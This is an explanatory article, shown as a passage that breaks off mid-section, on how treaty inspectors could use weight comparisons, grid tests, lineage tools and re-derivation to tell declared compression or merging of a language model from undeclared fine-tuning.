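# Telling compression and merging from hidden fine-tuning by comparing model weights

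## What an inspector compares, and what must be decided

An AI language model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets those numbers, and anyone who holds two versions of a model can subtract one list from the other to see what changed. This comparison could help to check an agreement that restricts AI training but allows people to compress the models they already have or merge several models into one. However, training, compression and merging all produce a new file of weights, and the file has no reliable label showing how it was made.

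Suppose a laboratory registers a model with an inspectorate, which keeps a copy of the weights as checkpoint A (a checkpoint is a saved file of all of a model's weights at one moment). Whether that copy can be trusted is a separate problem. Some months later the laboratory puts checkpoint B into service and declares that it is a 4-bit version of A, meaning the same model stored with fewer bits per weight so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The inspector has both files and must decide whether the declaration is true, in which case no further training took place. If it is false, the laboratory may have continued training A for a month, compressed the result, and declared only the compression. B would have the same size and format in either case, and most of its weights would be nearly the same.

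A is the parent, the declared starting point, and B is the child, the file the laboratory says it made from A.

### Weights, deltas and number formats

A model's weights are arranged in large rectangular tables, or matrices, and even a small model with half a billion weights has well over a hundred of them. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, writes the change that training makes to one matrix W as ΔW. An inspector can compute the same kind of difference, called the delta, for any pair of matching checkpoints by subtracting each weight in the parent from the corresponding weight in the child. A nonzero delta proves very little, because every operation an inspector might meet produces one, but its size and pattern might distinguish the operations.

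What shows up in a delta also depends on the number format. A computer cannot store every possible value, only those on a grid, and it rounds everything else to the nearest grid point. Most released models use BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps 8 significant binary digits. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) gives the gap between neighbouring BF16 values near a weight w as

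u(w) = 2^(⌊log₂|w|⌋ − 7)

which means: take the largest power of two that does not exceed the weight's size, and divide it by 128. The gap therefore lies between 1/256 and 1/128 of the weight itself. A weight that starts on a grid point has to cover half the gap before rounding carries it to the next one, so it must change by between 1/512 and 1/256 of its size, or about 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. Anything smaller leaves the stored value exactly as it was.

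Near 0.01, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so a weight must change by about 0.00003 to move the stored number. Weights of this size are typical. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) puts the median weight of Qwen2.5-7B, a widely used open model, at roughly 0.01. A single step of reinforcement learning at the paper's settings moves a weight by about 0.000003, so ten steps in the same direction would be just about enough to change the stored number. Training software usually keeps a more precise master copy in which such small steps add up, but an inspector who receives only the BF16 file never sees that copy. Where the software keeps no master copy, the steps are lost. Altaf's first experiments kept none, and 77 to 98 per cent of the weights never changed.

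In coarser formats, a weight must change more for the change to register. Using the same arithmetic, Miahi and Belilovsky project that a weight must change by about a sixteenth of its size in FP8, an 8-bit format, and by about a quarter in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, so small updates are far more likely to disappear in a compressed file.

### What each operation does to the weights

*Quantization* stores weights with fewer bits by rounding each to one of a small set of allowed values. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) describes how this works in GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers. The software divides the weights into small blocks and gives each weight a whole-number code, which can take sixteen values with 4 bits. Each block also has a scale, and multiplying the scale by the code approximately recovers the weight. With a scale of 0.005,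 a weight of 0.0123 gets the code 2 and returns as 0.010, so its delta is −0.0023. Nearly every weight changes, usually by no more than half a rounding step. The software chooses each scale through a small numerical search for the value that minimizes the block's rounding error. This search may give some weights more importance than others, based on statistics from running the model on sample text.

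*Pruning* sets selected weights to zero or removes them. In the simplest version, the delta is easy to recognise because it equals the old weight with its sign reversed at each pruned position and zero everywhere else. Some methods also adjust the surviving weights to make up for the loss, which makes the delta harder to recognise. Others remove whole rows or layers, so the two files no longer line up position by position.

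*Merging* combines the weights of several models by arithmetic, without training on data. The simplest merge is an average. Task arithmetic starts from a base model B and adds what each of several fine-tuned versions Wᵢ had learned on top of it:

W = B + Σᵢ λᵢ (Wᵢ − B)

Each difference Wᵢ − B is a task vector, and the λᵢ are mixing weights chosen by whoever does the merging. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) point out in *modelDNA* that the merged model is still a weighted sum of whole models, with weight 1 − Σλᵢ on the base. Their tool infers a model's ancestry from samples of its weights, and it can estimate the proportions of a mixture because merging is nearly linear.

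Two popular methods first remove some entries from the task vectors, because different fine-tunes tend to change the same weight in different directions. TIES drops the smallest entries of each task vector, chooses a positive or negative sign at each position by a vote, and averages only the entries with that sign. If three fine-tunes changed a weight by +0.004, +0.002 and −0.001, and all three entries survived the trimming, the chosen sign is positive and the merged change is +0.003. DARE deletes entries at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. Neither is exactly a weighted sum at any single position, though Bin Adil and Aamir argue that both behave like one on average. In all these cases, merging involves no training, but the merged model's delta from the base model comes from earlier training.

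*Supervised fine-tuning* continues training an existing model on examples of inputs and desired outputs. It changes almost all weights slightly. Altaf found that the resulting deltas have a few strong directions, or patterns of change across a whole matrix, and many weak ones.

In *reinforcement learning* the model produces its own answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use smaller steps than in supervised fine-tuning, because large steps make training unstable, and rounding to the BF16 grid then hides much of the change. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) compared released models with their parents and reported that typically 0.6 to 18.8 per cent of the stored weights were unchanged after supervised fine-tuning, against 36 to 92 per cent after reinforcement learning. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) also found more unchanged weights after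 reinforcement learning, across several algorithms, and found that the share of unchanged weights shrinks as training goes on. Miahi and Belilovsky observed that about 99 per cent of the weights receive some push at every step, and they attribute the small share of changed weights to rounding rather than to training that targets only a few weights.

*LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation, is a way to do either kind of fine-tuning while training far fewer numbers. The developer freezes the original matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product has the same shape. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds about 17 million numbers, a LoRA update of rank 16 requires training only 131,072. The developer can then add the product to the original weights, and the resulting file looks like any other checkpoint of that model. Before rounding, its delta has a rank of at most 16, which no ordinary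 fine-tune would produce by chance. Saving the sum in BF16 adds a little rounding noise to the delta.

### What the rules count as training

The distinction between these operations matters wherever a rule applies to training. The most explicit text is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that argues for an international halt to the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters" (here, its weights) by "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". The definition includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters".

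The treaty then sorts training runs by compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a run uses.

| Compute of the run | Treatment in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval, and inspectors monitor it |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, if the run is post-training | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |

Post-training means any training run after a model's initial large-scale training, and also covers all further training of models that existed before the treaty took effect. A hidden fine-tune of a registered older model would therefore be subject to the lower ceiling of 10²³ operations. Training compute is commonly approximated as six operations per weight per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. For a model with 70 billion weights, monitoring would begin at about 24 billion tokens of fine-tuning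 and the prohibition at about 240 billion. Plenty of ordinary fine-tuning uses far fewer than 24 billion tokens and would be lawful without notice.

Compression by plain rounding seems to fall outside the definition, because it optimises nothing. The same seems true of a plain average of two models, or a merge with mixing weights fixed in advance. Compression that searches for the best scale in each block is harder to classify, since read literally it is a search method that sets parameters, sometimes with the help of sample data. However, it takes so little compute that the 10²² threshold would exempt it anyway.

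Merges found by search are more borderline. A developer may try a thousand sets of mixing weights, score every candidate on a test, and keep the best. This uses no gradients, but the search determines the final model's parameters, so the phrase about large-scale hyperparameter searches fits it fairly well. Here too, the thresholds make the question much less important, because scoring a thousand candidates of 70 billion weights on a million tokens each takes around 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about one seventieth of the level at which monitoring starts.

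The compute used to train a merge's ingredients is a more serious matter, because the treaty's definitions include no rule for adding it up. Several fine-tunes that each stay below a threshold might therefore remain below it after they are merged, unless the treaty's technical body chose to treat them as one run. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which interpret the EU's AI Act, do include such a rule. Under them, the compute that went into the merged weights counts towards the merged model's cumulative training compute, and a model whose total exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk.

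The same guidelines set the other threshold for modified models. Someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new model, with a provider's legal duties, only if the changes significantly affect the model's capabilities, generality or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute. If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, the threshold is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and one third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning and minor modifications will stay below the threshold. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates", so quantization adds almost nothing to the total. It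 is less clear whether a modifier who merges in someone else's fine-tune must count the compute used to train it. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and its power to impose fines began in August 2026.

Both sets of rules base their thresholds on compute, but a file of weights does not record how much compute went into it. An inspector who finds undeclared training in checkpoint B has found a false declaration, but may not be able to tell from the delta alone whether the laboratory also crossed a threshold.

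### What is left over

The inspector's task fits in one line:

observed weights = declared operation (declared inputs) + residual

The residual is the part of the observed weights that the declared operation cannot account for. Liu and Tsai use nearly the same notation for quantized files, writing the file as Q = T(X; E), where T is the operation, X contains the original weights, the recipe, any calibration data and parts such as the tokenizer, and E is the computing environment. Anyone who publishes a 4-bit copy implicitly claims that this equation holds. A digital signature on the original model does not support this claim, and a signature on the copy shows only who published it, since a dishonest publisher can also sign an altered copy.

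For compressed models, the residual differs greatly from the delta. The weight of 0.0123 in the earlier example rounds to 0.010. If checkpoint B holds 0.010 at that position, the delta is −0.0023 and the residual is zero, because the declared rounding explains the whole change. If B holds 0.015, the delta is +0.0027, which is hardly any larger, but the residual is +0.005, a full rounding step that the declared rounding doesn't explain.

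Such a residual can have causes other than training. The laboratory may have described its recipe incompletely, or its hardware and software may have rounded intermediate results differently from the inspector's. When the declaration omits a setting, such as the mixing weights of a merge, the inspector has to estimate it, usually by choosing the value that makes the residual smallest. This can remove from the residual part of the change the inspector is looking for.

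A residual of zero is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the declared inputs account for B. If someone had tampered with A before the compression, an honest compression would carry the tampering into B and leave no residual. Liu and Tsai say their method cannot detect this.

Discussions of this topic often confuse three questions. The first is whether the two models are related at all, which has become fairly easy to answer for ordinary, undisguised models. Bin Adil and Aamir compared a 4-bit copy of the open model Mistral-7B with its parent using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated ones. The copy scored 0.998 against its parent and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape.

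Another question is which operation turned the parent into the child, and a high similarity score does little to answer it. Altaf checked seven pairs of base models and their official fine-tuned versions and found a cosine of 0.99 or more for every pair, so ordinary fine-tunes can fall in the same narrow range as the 4-bit copy. Establishing the direction of descent can also leave details of the operation unknown. *Witness Overlap* (2026), a method for deciding which of two related models descends from the other, placed merges on the correct side of their common ancestor in about 96 to 97 per cent of tests with one additional family member for reference, and in 97.5 per cent or more with all available members, but the experiment did not recover which models had been merged.

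The most important question for an agreement on training is whether anyone did anything beyond what was declared. B could be a 4-bit file made from something very like A, using exactly the software the laboratory named, and still contain a month of undeclared training. Correct answers to the other two questions therefore don't rule out a breach.

An inspector can miss a training run or accuse a laboratory that only did what it declared. Every threshold on the residual trades one error against the other, and people who work on the subject disagree about which is worse. Bin Adil and Aamir, whose tool publishes verdicts about named companies' models, treat a false accusation as the worst failure and let the tool abstain when the evidence is weak. Scher and colleagues base their treaty on the premise that the development of superintelligence "cannot be allowed to happen even once", which suggests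 that a missed run is worse. An inspectorate would have to weigh both errors, since a single missed run could defeat the agreement's purpose and a few false alarms could end the laboratories' cooperation.

There are three competing views on how to detect undeclared training. The first, which tools like modelDNA put into practice, is that inspectors can tell from the weights themselves which operation somebody applied, because rounding, mixing and learning leave different patterns. The second, which underlies Liu and Tsai's work, is that inspectors can settle the matter only by repeating the declared operation on the declared inputs and comparing the result with the observed file. The third, held by Scher and colleagues, is that inspectors have to check training while it happens, by monitoring what AI chips are doing. Their proponents work on different problems (disputes over who copied whose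 model, the security of downloaded software, and arms control) and have seldom argued with one another.

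## The view that weights show which operation produced them

Rounding, zeroing and averaging are simple arithmetic, and they leave numbers that training would almost never produce. People who infer a model's history from its weights think an inspector can find such numbers without training logs, data or help from the laboratory. That would be a great advantage, because a laboratory that hid a training run would presumably falsify its logs too.

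Most of the methods come from copying disputes. Bin Adil and Aamir recount that in July 2025 an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The spread of the weights in certain matrices changed similarly from layer to layer in both models, with a correlation of 0.927, compared with a typical 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the derivation, the group's analysis went offline, and no neutral party could repeat it. The accused company in such a dispute denies that the models are related, whereas a laboratory under inspection declares that they are, so a method can work well for copying disputes and still not meet an inspector's needs.

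### Family trees from weight distances

The idea of recovering a whole family tree from weights goes back to *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024), which proposed a method called MoTHer. About 60 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, had no useful record of their parentage, and the researchers asked whether they could infer it from the weights.

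MoTHer starts with the distance between models' weights. Fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way, so a parent and its child are usually closer together than two children of the same parent, and unrelated models are much farther apart. In a tree of 21 models, the average distance between two models' weights had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of generations between them. For LoRA fine-tunes, the method instead uses the rank of the difference between two models' weights. Fine-tunes of rank 8 and 16 from the same base can differ from each other by a matrix of rank 24, which is higher than the rank of either one's difference from the base.

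Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't show which model came first. For that, MoTHer uses kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains. For the weights w of one matrix, with mean μ,

kurtosis = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

where E stands for the average over the matrix. The fourth power makes outliers dominate. In the experiments, broad initial training raised the kurtosis and narrow fine-tuning lowered it, so among fine-tuned relatives the model with the highest value is probably the ancestor. The user has to tell the method which kind of training took place. An algorithm then looks for the tree that joins all the models at the lowest total cost, with a penalty for links that contradict the kurtosis.

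On 105 image models made by full fine-tuning, MoTHer correctly identified 94 per cent of the links between models, including their direction, and it made no mistakes on 105 LoRA fine-tunes of varying rank. Compression reduced its accuracy only slightly. On another set of image models, accuracy fell from 89 to 85 per cent when Horwitz and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the weights, and by less than one point when they quantized half of the models to 8 bits.

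### The grid test

A short distance between two models' weights shows that the models are related. Quantization leaves a much more specific trace because it forces every weight onto a grid, which an inspector can test for.

The first step is to align the two files so that each weight in the child lines up with its counterpart in the parent. Conversion software sometimes reorders the weights. For Llama-family models, the standard GGUF converter rearranges the rows of two attention matrices, and Bin Adil and Aamir had to reverse this before a quantized copy would match its parent. Some quantizers also rotate each matrix before rounding it, which mixes the weights so that none is unusually large. The rounded weights lie on a grid only in the rotated coordinates, so the inspector has to rotate the parent in the same way before comparing the two.

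Next comes the scale of each block. A file in a 4-bit format contains the scales, but if somebody has since saved the model in BF16, the inspector has to estimate them. The gaps between the distinct values in a block are all multiples of its scale, which usually gives it away. The scale may also be predictable from the parent. In the standard recipe, as *OneComp* (2026) sets it out, the scale is the block's range divided by the number of steps on the grid:

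s = (w_max − w_min) / (q_max − q_min)

The q values are the largest and smallest codes. Four bits give sixteen codes and fifteen steps between them, so a block whose weights run from −0.16 to 0.14 has a scale of 0.30 / 15 = 0.02. A block can be a whole matrix, a single row or a small group of weights within a row.

The inspector then counts the distinct values, of which a 4-bit block can have at most sixteen, and divides each weight by the scale to see whether the result is a whole number. Finally, the inspector compares each stored value with the parent. Four weights from the block above would come out like this:

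| Parent weight | Divided by 0.02 | Code | Stored weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.113 | 5.65 | 6 | 0.12 | +0.007 |
| −0.047 | −2.35 | −2 | −0.04 | +0.007 |
| 0.031 | 1.55 | 2 | 0.04 | +0.009 |
| 0.068 | 3.40 | 3 | 0.06 | −0.008 |

Every error is within half a step, which is 0.01, so each stored weight is the grid value nearest to its parent.

A whole block of weights is very unlikely to fall on a grid by chance. Between 0.0625 and 0.125, BF16 has about 41 values for every step of 0.02, and it has more per step among smaller numbers. An ordinary weight in that range would fall on the grid about once in 41 tries. If the weights were independent, the probability that 32 of them would all fall on it is around 10⁻⁵¹. Letting the inspector choose the best-fitting scale raises that probability, but not nearly enough to make chance a plausible explanation.

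This is the best evidence for the weight-reading view, but it applies mainly to models that were rounded and then saved in a wider format. In a 4-bit file, every weight lies on the grid because the format can't hold any other value, so the evidence has to come entirely from comparing the weights with the parent's.

Suppose the third weight in the example were stored as 0.02 instead of 0.04. It would still be on the grid, but its error would be −0.011, more than half a step, so 0.04 would be nearer to the original weight. *Optimal Post-Training Quantization Scales and Where to Find Them* (2026) offers a way to check whether the inspector has the wrong scale. A weight's code changes only when the scale crosses one of a finite number of transition points, each equal to the weight divided by the midpoint between two neighbouring grid values. Any scale between about 0.0194 and 0.0205 gives the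 original four codes. With the altered third code, the third weight needs a scale above 0.0206 and the first needs one below that, so no scale would produce this block by rounding to the nearest value.

A change made before the rounding could explain such a block, and further training is one such change. But some quantizers depart from nearest rounding on purpose. GPTQ, one of the standard methods for 4-bit compression, tries to preserve the output of each layer, and it accepts larger errors in individual weights to do so. Chen, Shabanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of LLM Quantization*, describe the procedure: GPTQ rounds one weight, then shifts those it has not yet rounded to compensate for the error, and goes on to the next. When it rounds weight j, it shifts each remaining weight k by

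shift of k = (Pₖⱼ / Pⱼⱼ) × (stored value of j − value of j before rounding)

where P is the inverse of XᵀX, a matrix that records how the layer's inputs X vary together on some sample text. In the example, rounding the first weight leaves an error of +0.007. If the ratio for the third weight is −0.2, GPTQ lowers that weight from 0.031 to 0.0296, and the nearest grid value is then 0.02. An entirely honest compression has produced the suspicious number.

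Chen and colleagues prove that GPTQ, when it works from the last weight to the first, is the same as a classic algorithm for finding a nearby point on a lattice. Their proof gives an upper limit on the error in a layer's output, which holds if no weight falls outside the range of the grid. An inspector could check a declared GPTQ file against this limit, which would be fairer than comparing it with nearest rounding. But the check needs the sample text, and an inspector who has it could run GPTQ again instead.

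The inspector should therefore judge weights that were not rounded to the nearest quantized value according to the method the laboratory declared. Even a few need an explanation if it declared plain rounding, but the inspector should expect many if it declared GPTQ.

The grid can also reveal the format. Dai and Fan (2026), in *Do You Feel Dizzy?*, designed a row of numbers that rounds differently in each of nine formats, because a value that lies exactly on one format's grid shifts when rounded to another's. They built the row into a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, and trained added neurons to read it. The model's output then identified its format correctly in 99.9 per cent of trials. The formats also differ in how far they move the weights. In the same model, the median weight changed by 0.55 per cent in an 8-bit format and by 30 per cent in a 2-bit one.

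Two details in Dai and Fan would complicate an inspection. When the popular software llama.cpp compresses a model to about 5 bits or fewer, it mixes several formats within one file by default, so the inspector has to identify the grid for each matrix separately. Converting a BF16 model to a 32-bit format keeps the same values, so the conversion leaves no trace in the weights.

An inspector also cannot assume that the grid is evenly spaced. Some formats place more of their values near zero, where most weights are. *SHq* (2026) describes a method that learns the grid's values and lets each block use either the grid or its mirror image, depending on the sign of the block's scale. An inspector would have to infer the grid from the file or get it from the declaration, and a fit between the weights and the grid is weaker evidence the more freely the grid can be chosen.

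Even a perfect grid shows only that rounding came last, so it can't rule out training before the compression.

### The zeros of pruning

Pruned models allow a similar test. A trained weight is almost never exactly zero, so a large number of exact zeros is good evidence of pruning. The positions of the zeros can help identify the method. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, sets the smallest weights to zero. Pruning half of the four example weights this way would leave 0.113, 0, 0 and 0.068. If the child had a zero in place of −0.047 but kept 0.031, simple magnitude pruning could not explain it, though a method that ranks weights by their effect on the output might.

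The number of zeros can also be informative, because people tend to choose round percentages when pruning. In the pruning test by Horwitz and colleagues, the models had 85,524,480 prunable weights. The software removed exactly half of them at a setting of 50 per cent, and 8,552,438 at 10 per cent, which is ten fewer than an exact tenth.

However, zeros don't show what happened to the remaining weights. *Rethink the Role of Neural Decoders in Quantum Error Correction* (2026) describes a common practice, applied here to small networks that correct errors in quantum computers. The software ranks all the weights by size, sets the smallest to zero, and then trains the rest for up to 30 more passes through the data while the zeros stay fixed. The finished file has the same zeros as a model that was only pruned, but its other weights have had a good deal of further training.

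An inspector who has the parent model can often detect this. After simple pruning, every surviving weight should equal its parent exactly, so any difference needs an explanation. Pruning methods that adjust the surviving weights to compensate for the removed ones weaken this check, just as GPTQ weakens the check for nearest rounding.

### Why lossy operations reveal direction

Rounding weights to a grid destroys information. With a step of 0.02, every weight between 0.11 and 0.13 becomes 0.12, and the original value can't be recovered from the rounded one. So if two models are closely related and only one has weights on a grid, that one was probably derived from the other. The same reasoning applies when only one model has many weights that are exactly zero.

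*Stemma*, a research prototype that a developer using the name NagaYu released in 2026, puts this reasoning into practice. For a pair of models, it computes several features that change sign when the two swap places, such as how much more grid-like one is than the other. It combines them into a log-likelihood ratio, a number that is far from zero when the evidence clearly favours one direction, and it abstains when the number is close to zero. The developer made 20 checkpoints with known histories and reported the results for each kind of relation:

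| Relation between parent and child | Pairs | Direction | Average strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 3 | All correct | 2.80 |
| Pruning | 2 | All correct | 2.65 |
| Extra words added to the vocabulary | 2 | All correct | 4.98 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | Abstained | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1 | Abstained | 0.01 |
| Continued initial training | 1 | Abstained | 0.02 |

Seven correct answers out of seven is very little data. A tool that was right only 65 per cent of the time would get all seven right about once in twenty attempts. The strength of the evidence is more than a hundred times as large for the lossy operations as for training, and this difference is more impressive than the score. The argument from lost information still supports the result more than the experiment does.

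The developer relied on that argument too. *Stemma direction model*, the card published with the tool's settings, reports an attempt to learn those settings from 21 pairs. The learned settings treated a grid as a sign that a model was the parent. The card calls this "physically impossible", and the developer kept the hand-chosen settings.

A 4-bit model can be the parent of a BF16 model. Dequantization alone can't restore what rounding removed, but someone can expand the 4-bit model to BF16 and continue training it. The parent's weights then lie on a grid and the child's do not, so a rule that always picks the rounded model as the child gets the pair backwards. After light training, the child's weights would probably still cluster around the parent's grid points, which a careful inspector could notice.

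Fine-tuning loses no information in this obvious way, and simple rules for inferring its direction have proved unreliable. One such rule was that weights grow during training. *Stemma* compared eight matrices in each of two small models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the weights had grown in all eight matrices of SmolLM2-135M and shrunk in all eight of Qwen2.5-0.5B. MoTHer's kurtosis rule also does worse on language models than on the image models in MoTHer's own experiments. *Witness Overlap*, which presents another direction-finding method, tested the kurtosis rule on 16 families of language models and found that it gave the right direction for 74.4 per cent of parent-child pairs. For models trained on human preferences or by reinforcement learning, the rule was right 53.3 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected by chance.

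*Witness Overlap* itself does much better by using a third related model. Different fine-tunes of one parent usually move the weights in unrelated directions, so the paths from the parent to two of its children are nearly at right angles, with a cosine close to 0. From one of the children, the paths to the parent and to the sibling both lead towards the parent, so they overlap. If the two fine-tunes moved the weights equally far and at exact right angles, that cosine is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The rule is therefore to pick as the parent the model from which the paths overlap least. With one extra family member, it oriented 95.3 per cent of the pairs correctly, and it was also right in 99.25 per cent of tests in which only the child had been quantized to 8 bits.

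Merges break an assumption behind many of these trees, that a model moves farther from its ancestor with each generation. Averaging two fine-tunes partly cancels the changes each one made. In an example from *Stemma*, two fine-tunes were 0.00082 and 0.00161 away from their common ancestor, but their merge was only 0.00068 away, so judging by distance makes the merge look older than the models it came from.

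For an inspection, working out which model was derived from the other is often the easier part of the problem. If the inspectorate has held a copy of A since before B existed, A can't be derived from B. Evidence about the direction of descent is more useful when a laboratory registers both files on the same day, or produces the alleged parent only after an inspector asks for it.

### From signals to verdicts

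Bin Adil and Aamir designed modelDNA for an outsider with a laptop who wants to know where a suspicious model on Hugging Face came from. The tool uses four families of signals, all from earlier research. It measures the spread of the weights in each layer, which is the signal from the Pangu dispute. It compares the short lists of scaling factors and offsets that sit between the large matrices, and it takes the cosine between samples of the matrices' weights. It also compares the matrices' largest singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. Singular values don't change when somebody reorders or rotates the matrix, so they provide a check when the direct comparisons fail.

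For each matrix, the tool uses a formula to turn the matrix's role and layer number into 32 starting points, then reads 16,384 consecutive weights from each. The samples therefore come from the same positions in any two models of the same shape, and about half a million weights are enough to estimate the cosine for the whole matrix. Sampling a model with 7 billion weights takes about two minutes and 100 to 300 megabytes of downloads, compared with 15 gigabytes for the full file. An inspector who has both files does not need to sample, but the method would help an inspectorate search thousands of registered models for a possible parent.

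A statistical model then turns the signals into a probability that the two models are related. If a signal is missing, for instance because the matrices have different shapes, the tool fills in the average value for unrelated models, so a gap can't count as evidence of a relation. A probability of 0.90 or more counts as a match. Between 0.50 and 0.90 the tool reports that the models may belong to the same family and declines to go further. There are eight possible verdicts:

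- exact copy
- quantized copy
- fine-tune
- same lineage, for heavier retraining
- likely merge
- same family, unresolved
- no match
- insufficient evidence

Bin Adil and Aamir tested the tool on 15 public models whose publishers had documented their origins, comparing them with eight candidate parents. They scored 13 of the models and excluded two because they expected the tool to abstain on them. It identified the right parent for all 13, and none of 107 unrelated pairs reached the threshold for a match. The lowest probability for a true parent was 0.94. The highest for an unrelated pair was 0.66, which would have led to an abstention. This is a strong result for a tool that reads about 2 per cent of each file, but 107 pairs are too few to show that false matches are rare enough for an inspectorate that makes thousands of comparisons.

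The two excluded models show where the method stops working. One was SOLAR-10.7B, whose developer stacked copied layers to turn a 32-layer model into a 48-layer one. The tool reported no match because the layers no longer lined up. The other was a GPTQ copy in a packed format that the tool can't read, but the tool still ranked the true parent first by using the parts of the file that GPTQ had left unchanged.

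### Centered residual signatures

Comparing weights position by position fails if someone reorders them. The hidden units in a layer have no natural order, so a model's owner can shuffle them without changing what the model does. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, shuffled the units in fine-tuned versions of four well-known models, and the ordinary cosine similarity with the parent lost more than 93 per cent of its signal each time. Their alternative measure, the centered residual signature, doesn't change under this shuffling.

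It relies on the structure of modern language models, in which each block computes a correction and adds it to its input. In the simplest case, the block uses two matrices: W_in spreads the input over a large number of hidden units, and W_out brings the result back to the original size. Multiplying them gives a square matrix

M = W_out W_in

Training tends to give M a strong diagonal, and this happens in unrelated models as well, so the diagonal says little about ancestry. Thakur and Khoury therefore subtract its average from every diagonal entry:

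R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

Here d is the number of rows, tr(M) is the sum of the diagonal entries, and I is the matrix with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If M has the rows (−3, 1) and (0.5, −1), the average of its diagonal is −2, and R has the rows (−1, 1) and (0.5, 1). The block's signature is R flattened into one list and scaled to length 1. The lineage score is the average cosine between the signatures of matching blocks in the two models. In a test on small language models, removing the diagonal average reduced the score of independently trained models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

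Shuffling the hidden units multiplies W_in by a matrix P that changes the order of its rows, and the columns of W_out have to change in the same way for the model to keep working. The new product is

(W_out Pᵀ)(P W_in) = W_out W_in

because Pᵀ undoes P. The same happens if somebody doubles the weights going into a hidden unit and halves those coming out. A rotation of the data that flows between blocks would change the signature, but in common models the learned scaling factors between blocks prevent such a rotation from leaving the model's behaviour intact.

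Thakur and Khoury tested the score on language models of about 30 million weights, tiny by current standards. Copies quantized to 8 or 6 bits scored 0.999 against their parents. Models with 30 to 70 per cent of their weights pruned averaged 0.937, with a low of 0.855, while no unrelated model scored above 0.004. For merges, they used even smaller networks, mixing a reference model with an unrelated one in varying proportions, and the score rose almost steadily with the reference model's share. Among full-sized public models, two ordinary fine-tunes of LLaMA-2-7B scored 0.995 and 0.996. CodeLlama, which Meta made by training the same base much further on code, scored 0.336. Seven independently trained models of the same shape all scored below 0.001.

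A developer can train a new model from scratch to imitate the outputs of an existing one, which is called distillation. The new model inherits no weights, so comparing weights can't link it to the original. In the small-model test, such imitations scored 0.002. Weight comparison therefore misses this kind of copying in disputes, but that is much less of a problem for an inspector. If a laboratory declared a distilled model to be a compressed copy of A, the low score would show that the claim was false.

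### Relatedness without the operation

Like the plain cosine, these other scores identify related models well but barely distinguish the operations. In the small-model test by Thakur and Khoury, quantized copies averaged 0.999 and models with a merged-in LoRA fine-tune averaged 0.998. *Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes another fingerprint that survives reordering, based on the singular values of products of attention matrices. Compared with Llama-2-7B, the fine-tuned model Vicuna and a merged model both scored 0.9760, and a model pruned by half and then retrained scored 0.9727.

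The scores' designers wanted signals that persist through fine-tuning, compression and merging, because a thief might use any of them, so the scores can't show which one took place. The grid left by rounding and the zeros left by pruning do come from the operation itself, but they only show that somebody rounded or pruned the model at some point. Merges are a partial exception, because an inspector who has the models that were likely merged can often recover their proportions.

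The people who build these tools acknowledge this. Thakur and Khoury say their score doesn't establish ownership or which model came first, and *Stemma* abstains on fine-tuning. Bin Adil and Aamir describe each positive verdict as statistical consistency with derivation, not proof. Their tool separates quantized copies from fine-tunes mainly by how high the cosine is. It found the right parent for one of the 13 models, a light fine-tune of Llama-2-7B, but labelled the model a quantized copy. They conclude that the tool would have to examine the delta instead of relying on a similarity threshold to identify the operation correctly as well.

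## The view that only repeating the declared operation settles the matter

A laboratory under inspection has already declared which operation it used, so the inspector does not need to infer it from the weights. The inspector can repeat that operation on checkpoint A and compare the output with checkpoint B, a check called re-derivation. If the two files are identical bit for bit, applying the declared operation to A fully explains B, and any training in between had no effect on B.

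Programmers already check software this way. A user who downloads a program can't easily tell whether it came from the published source code, so some projects make sure that anyone who rebuilds the program gets exactly the same file. Debian, a large Linux distribution, continually rebuilds its packages under deliberately varied conditions, and Liu and Tsai report that more than 96 per cent of them come out identical. Liu and Tsai wanted to know whether the same check would work for quantized models, and their study is the main evidence for this view.

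### Why an exact match would be enough

Suppose an honest compression of A can produce only one file. The inspector makes that file and compares its hash with B's. A hash is a short string computed from every bit of a file, so changing a single weight changes it, and with a modern hash function nobody knows how to construct two different files that share one. If the hashes differ, B is not the output of the declared compression.

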